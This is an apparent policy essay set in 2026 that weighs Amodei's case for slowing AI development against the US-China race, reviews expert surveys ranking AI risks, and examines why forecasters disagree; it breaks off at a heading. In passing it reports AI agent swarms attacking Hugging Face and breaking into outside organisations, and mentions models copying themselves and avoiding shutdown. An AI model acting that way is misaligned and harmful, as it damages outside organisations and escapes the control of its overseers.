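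By September the company's chief executive wanted to start using the lead to slow down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. Now he believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

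Amodei proposed three steps. Every leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help them, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

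Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The condition is hard to reconcile with the extra year or two, because a slowdown that used up the whole American lead would last only about seven months. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to chips, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that he supports for this purpose.

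*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. An American company that fell level with its Chinese rival might also be able to pull ahead again. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast once the two were equally capable. The American company could not pull ahead if its rival kept stealing its work, but Parrack says slowing down would give laboratories time to secure themselves against spies.

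Some people reject the plan outright. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had declared that whoever wins AI wins. Bauschard makes almost the opposite complaint. He thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI in general will escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese state. Amodei partly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they kept it.

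A harder problem is that Anthropic's nearest competitor is OpenAI, not a Chinese company. In the race model, *n* is the number of teams, not countries. If Anthropic alone spent seven months on safety, OpenAI would probably overtake it before any Chinese company did. American companies could be years ahead of China and still cut corners on safety to beat each other, unless they carried out Amodei's second step.

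That step needs somebody to set the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but he doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. The leading company gains the most from a rule that keeps everyone in their current position. Governments may not be much more reliable, though. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, so it might extend the lead without ever using the extra time for safety.

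### What do precautions cost in time?

The first serious estimate of how far safety measures would set the United States back in its competition with China was reassuring. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander started from America's roughly tenfold advantage in computing power, which he took to be worth a lead of one to two years. He then estimated the effect of the laws under discussion, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

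He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do such tests, at $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, the demands he expected next. With costs up by 2%, an American model that would have been ten times as big as China's best would be about 9.8 times as big.

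If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, a 2% loss amounts to only three to six days. Alexander acknowledged that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply costs by 2.6 and use up five to ten months, roughly the whole American lead in models.

Selling chips to China would shrink the American lead more than safety tests would. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington allowed large sales, less than twice as much. A politician who opposes safety tests because of China but supports chip exports is therefore opposing the policy that would reduce the lead less.

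The laws that Alexander assessed did not call for a slowdown, but the proposals of autumn 2026 do. In November Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

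A waiting period would buy more time. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay those milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the policy stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges and come from a model of events that have never happened.

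Precautions may also save time. Parrack notes that by late October failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace had prevented some of these problems, it might not have slowed OpenAI overall.

Each of these measures would fit inside a seven-month lead, but Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether they are enough. Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he says little about needing China's help. Lifland and his colleagues think this would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. They would resume only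 if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so nobody can say with any confidence how long it would take to learn. A lead can provide enough time if learning takes months, but if it takes years, only an agreement with China can. An all-out American effort to stay ahead would make that agreement harder to reach.

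Many politicians would instead give up safety rules to gain speed. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this does not bring security. His first reason is that leads don't last. By one measure, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a brief advantage. This is a good argument against deregulation, but it also counts against Amodei's position, because a government can't use a lead for safety later if the lead has disappeared by then.

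Abiri also denies that deregulation reliably speeds up innovation. Clear rules can attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. The effect on innovation depends on the rule. Alexander thinks safety tests are cheap, but he worries about a Colorado law that would make schools, hospitals and businesses assess every year whether their AI systems discriminate. The law could discourage them from using AI at all, and he expects China to compete hardest over putting AI to use.

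Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less safe. He says it gives adversaries tools for information warfare, then makes biological weapons easier to build, and in the long run guarantees that someone will deploy AGI that nobody can control. "Guarantees" is too strong, since a careful company can take more precautions than weak rules require. But he is right that a government that drops safety tests to beat China may expose its own citizens to dangers that have nothing to do with China.

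### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed both in a bulletin, *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the cold-war "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

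The channel could still be useful. The American agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 could as easily have broken into a Chinese hospital or power company, and Beijing might have taken that for a deliberate attack. Using the channel to explain quickly what had happened could prevent a crisis, if Beijing believed the explanation. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Both measures address the danger of war, but they don't slow the AI race.

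The two governments' accounts differ even on what to call the technology. The White House said both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI". ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control, with Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

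In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he hoped to work with China on a channel for reporting risks and to compare standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition, so it is unclear what the guardrails would cover. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

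An agreement to slow down would require much more, because each country would have to check that the other was complying. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building might be able to tell, if the government allowed them in. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so monitoring big data centres would not work for ever.

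Inspections could also increase the danger, because they would show each side how close the other was, and in the race model knowing this usually makes teams take more risks. But the model's teams can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Inspections are therefore safer as part of a deal that limits both sides than as a first step towards one.

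Some forms of cooperation need little trust. A country can share safety research on its own initiative, without inspecting anything in return. Neither country wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the cold war, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also want Chinese experts to join existing international forums on AI safety. Sharing has a drawback, because safety research can also make AI more capable. Training on people's ratings, for example, made chatbots better behaved and much more useful.

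Sharing research would make a race less dangerous without slowing it. To get a slowdown, the United States would have to offer China something or threaten it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States maintains its export controls, but if Salib is right, China will not agree to slow down on terms that preserve the American lead.

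## What do informed people say when asked to rank the risks?

No large survey seems to have asked experts to choose between online harms, a Chinese lead and catastrophe. Since 2024, researchers have questioned AI scientists, security officials, foreign-policy specialists and AI safety leaders about related dangers, and their answers appear to conflict. In one survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In another, the typical AI safety leader put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 25%. Part of this gap exists because the surveys questioned different groups, and much of the rest because they asked different questions.

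### One panel, several rankings

The most detailed ranking comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study from a project linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. The researchers questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

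For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 3 meant up to 99 casualties, level 4 up to a million deaths and level 5 more than a million. Other kinds of harm could also reach level 5, including a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy. These five risks had the highest average severity:

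| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| **Concentration of power** | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| **False information** | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The five risks have almost the same mean severity, but experts gave false information a much lower chance of catastrophe than the other four. The same answers can produce both results because a mean doesn't show how widely the points are spread. Suppose an expert divides the points for one risk equally between levels 3 and 4, and the points for another equally among levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both risks have a mean severity of 3.5, but the first has no chance of catastrophe (level 5) and the second has a 25% chance.

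The mean also treats the step from level 3 to level 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the first can mean thousands of extra deaths and the second millions. The chance of catastrophe is therefore more useful than the mean to anyone who mainly wants to prevent deaths. But even that column can't rank existential risk, because level 5 has no upper limit.

A catastrophe in these estimates need not involve mass death. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, and a cyberattack that did as much damage would count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also warn against combining the risks. Their panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those risks were independent,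 the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more. But one event could count under several risks, and nobody asked the experts for a combined figure.

Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap. Different specialists also rated different risks, and people may specialise in a danger because it alarms them.

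The last column shows the experts' estimates if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, and it puts the risks in yet another order. Competitive dynamics drops by about ten points, while environmental harm, which isn't among the five most severe risks, draws level with dangerous capabilities and weapons at 12%. A government deciding where to spend money might care more about how far a risk would fall than how high it starts. But Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk that starts high also has more room to fall.

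MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* then asked every expert to pick the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their specialism. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth at 21.6% each. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which the paper defines to include emotional dependence on AI, ranked 20th by severity but eighth by concern. Advocates of any of the three framings could find support in these results by choosing the right measure.

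### One greatest worry, or a probability

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of researchers who had recently published AI papers. They were invited to take part in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into about fifty categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%), while existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that speculative, long-term risks receive.

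The exact figure depends on how the team drew the categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" separately from existential risk. All five together come to 12%, which is an upper limit because a single answer could belong to as many as three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story". Some people who wrote about malicious use may have meant engineered pandemics and others scams, but few gave details, so nobody can tell how many meant each.

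Even 12% sounds hard to reconcile with an earlier survey of a similar population. In autumn 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer in their *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) was 5%, so about half the researchers who received this question put the probability at 5% or higher.

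One person could easily have given both kinds of answer. A researcher might be almost certain that AI will spread misinformation, put the chance of extinction at 5%, and still name misinformation as the bigger worry because it is already happening. Advocates of putting catastrophe first would calculate that a 5% chance of extinction outweighs nearly everything else, but O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what worried them and didn't ask them to make that calculation.

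They criticise the earlier survey for treating researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future, and for leaving little room for uncertainty or other concerns. The criticism is fair, because a researcher who had never thought about extinction would still have had to give a number. An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but it favours whatever comes to mind first, which in the summer of 2024 was often misinformation or careless use.

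Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. These answers are inconsistent, because a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster with any AI-related cause. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. If a dozen extra words can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% in expert surveys deserves little weight.

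AI safety leaders gave much higher figures. In February 2026, before a meeting about existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with individual estimates from 5% to 95%. Grace and colleagues had asked about almost the same outcome in their broader question, so the wording can't explain much of the gap. AI had advanced a good deal between the two surveys, but the bigger reason is probably that the attendees worked on AI safety, since few people devote their careers to preventing something they consider very unlikely.

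The leaders' answers were less predictable when the organisers asked which dangers should receive more resources. Nearly three-quarters wanted more effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. On average, the leaders leaned slightly against spending more on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. They may still have considered misaligned AI just as dangerous or more so, since people can think a problem is very serious but already gets enough money.

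### The same officials on misuse, control and extinction

A survey of American security specialists shows how much one group's answers can vary from question to question. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years.

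When asked to name the three greatest threats from AI to American national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. On this evidence, loss of control is a secondary worry, since 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI, which tied for third with security flaws in AI systems.

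But the same officials thought AI was fairly likely to operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33%, and 87% of them put the chance at 10% or more. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%. Most gave less than a 1% chance that AI would cause extinction within fifty years.

A typical respondent, then, thought only a small fraction of the ways AI might escape control would end in extinction. "Outside human control" could describe anything from an AI takeover to a single agent ignoring its instructions for a few hours. It arguably describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI disclosed that attack on 21 July, six days after the survey closed, so the answers don't reflect anything the officials learned from it.

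Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked officials how likely a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people is before 2050. Of the officials, 26% put the probability at 10% or more, and most of the others gave a lower figure, commonly between 1% and 5%. The officials also said how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, would accept only a risk below 1%, but 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

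The institute's summary highlights that 61% put the danger at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 of the 111 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% represents about 34 people, or fewer than a third of everyone who took part. It also includes people who put the danger in the same range as their limit, and only 45% put it in a higher range. Many officials seem to think the country is running a risk they wouldn't choose to run, but the figures don't show that most of them do.

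### What the lists leave out

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign-policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that the experts' "top concerns" were job displacement, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain influence over their regulators. The experts could choose only from the dangers the survey listed, so this result doesn't necessarily show that they considered extinction and China and ranked them lower.

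The experts had answered a much narrower question. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked where institutions' failure to keep up with AI was most likely to cause social or political instability. It offered four answers: the three that became top concerns, and courts unable to deal with harm from AI. Respondents could write in another answer, but extinction would have been an odd reply to a question about institutions falling behind. The results therefore don't show how the experts rank the three framings, though they give some indication of which institutions the experts trust least.

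The choice of options most affects how competition with China ranks, because the Delphi study's 24 risks don't include losing the AI race. The study defines "competitive dynamics" as developers or states rushing out unsafe systems to gain an advantage. People who fear a Chinese lead would therefore be wrong to read the high score for that risk as support for their view, since it measures concern about the race itself.

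The top threat in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' study, an adversary misusing AI, is also ambiguous. The adversary could be the Chinese government or a terrorist, and a longer American lead over China would help more against the Chinese government. Asked directly about relations with China, 54% of the officials expected AI to increase the risk of escalation and 7% expected it to reduce the risk. Those answers are evidence of concern about war, which could happen whichever country was ahead in AI.

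Their questions about the armed forces come closer to testing the framing. Security officials ranked their three main concerns about the military use of AI. AI that speeds up operations beyond commanders' ability to keep control came first, and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation came second. Even these officials ranked the erosion of America's technological superiority by adversaries' systems third, behind two dangers that come from the military's own machines. They might have answered differently about economic power or political influence.

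AI researchers hardly mentioned competition with China. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 0.2% of the answers, from about seven people, concerned international competition or conflict. Only a quarter of the respondents who gave their country worked in the United States, and a computer scientist asked about AI in general has less reason than a Pentagon official to think about China.

Dividing a danger into several options can also lower its rank. The Delphi study separated accidental falsehoods, deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared reality, all of which belong to the online-harms framing. About 22% of the experts chose disinformation as a top concern, and about 22% chose the loss of a shared reality. Some probably chose both, so the two figures can't be added, but a single category for "damage to public debate" would almost certainly have come first. Any top-three question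 makes respondents choose some risks over others. Framing experiments can test whether attention to one risk also reduces attention to others outside a survey.

Some experts object to ranking. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and others over two rounds in 2024. Participants complained that some of the ranking questions were hard to answer and that they considered many options equally important, so the second round had no ranking questions. When a survey requires a ranking, respondents may give one even if they don't believe in it.

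### Who chose to answer

Severin Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to explore their disagreements about existential risk in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Survey results also differ for the simpler reason that each survey reached a different subset of the people who could be called experts.

CFR's overall result depended heavily on the age of its respondents. The survey drew on the organisation's own members and partner institutes, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Overall, 54% expected the ability to build frontier models to spread to dozens of countries and other groups by 2035, while 46% expected it to stay with two or three. But only 32% of the oldest group expected it to stay concentrated, compared with 53% of people aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, a majority of about 57% would have expected concentration.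 The question matters to the argument about China because being ahead is worth more if few others can catch up.

The security survey has similar weaknesses. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used a convenience sample, inviting people they could reach through professional networks and earlier participants' suggestions. They sent 350 invitations and acknowledge that people with a special interest in AI's risks were probably more likely to respond. They also showed everyone the options in the same order, which can favour the ones near the top.

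The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, supported the survey and was a partner in it. Its involvement is a reason to ask why so many of the questions concern loss of control and acceptable levels of catastrophe, but a weaker reason to doubt the answers. Most of the officials put the probability of extinction below 1%, a result that would do little to help an organisation trying to show that officials fear extinction.

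O'Donovan and colleagues had far more respondents, but they emailed 99,516 authors and got 4,260 usable responses, or about 4%, so they can't rule out that their respondents differ from other researchers. Still, the bias would have to be very large to overturn their main result. If researchers whose greatest worry was existential risk had been half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be between 6% and 7% instead of 3.4%.

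That calculation doesn't account for changes since the survey. The researchers answered two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and more than three-quarters of them worked at universities or research organisations, while companies were building the most capable systems. In 2024, 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. If the events of 2026 persuaded more researchers that AGI was coming, their answers might be different now, though such worries were rare even among those who already thought it inevitable.

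The Delphi panel had another kind of bias. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI's risks, partly through a public form where people could nominate themselves, and they admit that such specialists may be more concerned than other experts. Some people also took part in more than one of these projects. Tkeshelashvili, for example, led the security survey and is a listed author of the Delphi study, many of whose authors were also on the panel. Agreement between the two surveys is therefore slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they came from completely separate communities.

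### Answers that survive a change of question

Even so, deliberate misuse came first in the security officials' top threes, the researchers' written answers and the Delphi panel's top concerns. Misinformation or disinformation came second or third in each. The three groups worked in different professions and answered in different years, and one had no list to choose from, so the wording of a single question can't explain the pattern.

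Misuse belongs to all three framings, so experts' worry about it doesn't settle which framing should come first. Fraud with a cloned voice is an online harm, an attack by Chinese military hackers is part of the competition with China, and an engineered pandemic would be a catastrophe. A politician could truthfully say that experts worry most about misuse and then propose a law against deepfakes, tighter export controls or compulsory tests of whether AI models can help make biological weapons.

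Concentration of power also ranks high in several surveys, although it has no framing of its own. The Delphi panel ranked it second among its concerns. In Ojanen and colleagues' study, 55% of the Europeans in the first round were especially concerned about it as a risk to democratic societies, compared with 46% for disinformation. Only 3.9% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named it as their greatest worry, but that was slightly more than named existential risk.

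Answers about probability vary much more. Typical estimates ranged from less than 1% for extinction, given by the security officials, to 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, given by the safety leaders. Citing either number as what "experts think" is poor practice unless the group is named.

### Safety against speed

Some surveys ask people to choose between policies instead of dangers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked officials how the country should balance the speed of AI development against safety. The largest group, 38%, chose a balanced approach, while 32% leaned towards safety or strongly preferred it and 29% did the same for speed. The three-point gap between safety and speed amounts to three or four of the 111 respondents, so "evenly divided" would be more accurate than the report's description of the result as slightly skewed towards caution.

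An official who prefers speed doesn't necessarily want to race to AGI. Asked which kind of AI the country should prioritise, only 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, roughly what a race to AGI would produce. The officials saw the greatest benefits of AI in cyber defence and intelligence analysis. Many also complained about slow procurement, so an official could want the Pentagon to buy software faster and still want companies such as OpenAI to slow down.

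The American public appears more cautious than the officials. Brandt and Segal cite a March 2026 poll in which 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The question didn't mention any drawbacks of regulation, and people often favour rules until they hear the drawbacks. In a 2025 Gallup poll that did mention one, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Gallup conducted the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology and which had no obvious reason to seek that result. Most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

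The 9% and the officials' 29% aren't directly comparable, because the officials could choose a middle position, while the public had to take a side or say they didn't know. Among officials who took a side, about 48% chose speed, still far more than in the public poll. The phrase "data security" may also have attracted people whose main fear was identity theft, so we can't tell from the 80% how many would slow AI down to prevent a catastrophe.

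In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, three-quarters of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to make America the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made caution sound like a way of beating America's enemies. A more demanding question would be whether careful testing is still worth doing if it might let China catch up six months sooner.

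## Why do people with the same information disagree?

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must arrive at the same estimate of a probability if they start from identical beliefs and all know one another's estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is the doubtful one in practice.

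People who have read the same reports about AI can disagree about its risks for at least six reasons. They may forecast AI's progress or judge China's intentions differently, or differ in how much they trust institutions to correct mistakes. They may disagree about what counts as evidence for an event that has never happened. They may also have different values, and their jobs and colleagues may draw them towards a particular answer.

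### Eight weeks of argument

A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, and long debate barely narrowed the gap.

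The organisers tried again in April and May 2023 with people who disagreed even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried specialists read background material, argued online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

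The participants were forecasting an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not have counted. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments explained little of even that small drop. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

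Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Such stubbornness isn't unique to debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, it described a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to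 3.4% after one answer or 0.4% after the other. Even after more than tripling, the sceptic's estimate would still be far below 25%.

Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks. They disagreed about four later developments:

- how long it would take AI to far surpass people at everything that matters
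- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond

When the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, which matters for policy because a government that expects the danger in 2400 can leave it to later governments.

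The institute picked these people because they disagreed, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped choose the worried ones, so the size of the gap isn't evidence of how much experts in general disagree. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would influence them more than theory would. That was three years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so it would be worth asking them again.

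### How soon, and what then?

Experts' forecasts of AI's progress vary widely too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts who answer forecasting questions every month. In 2025, the most optimistic quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, by 2040. The least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

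Experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's answers came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought AGI would probably arrive before 2100. If it did, the expert's middle estimate was 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier and a one in four chance of later than 2065. Two people who accept that forecast could still plan for different dates, one for the 2030s and the other for the 2060s.

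People may not be divided mainly by when they expect AGI, though. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and how fast the American economy would grow in each case. This let the researchers separate disagreement about the technology from disagreement about its effects. For growth up to 2030, disagreement about effects accounted for 16.1% of the total variation, and disagreement about the pace of progress accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

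The contrast is probably too sharp. Two economists who imagined "rapid" progress may have had quite different machines in mind, so part of their disagreement about effects may have been about capabilities. But the sceptics and worried forecasters had a similar quarrel, since they agreed that powerful AI was coming and disagreed about what would follow.

Past accuracy doesn't settle which side to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did equally well across all the subjects, which included climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting AI's test scores three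 years ahead is also a different skill from forecasting extinction in 2100.

### Evidence for something that has never happened

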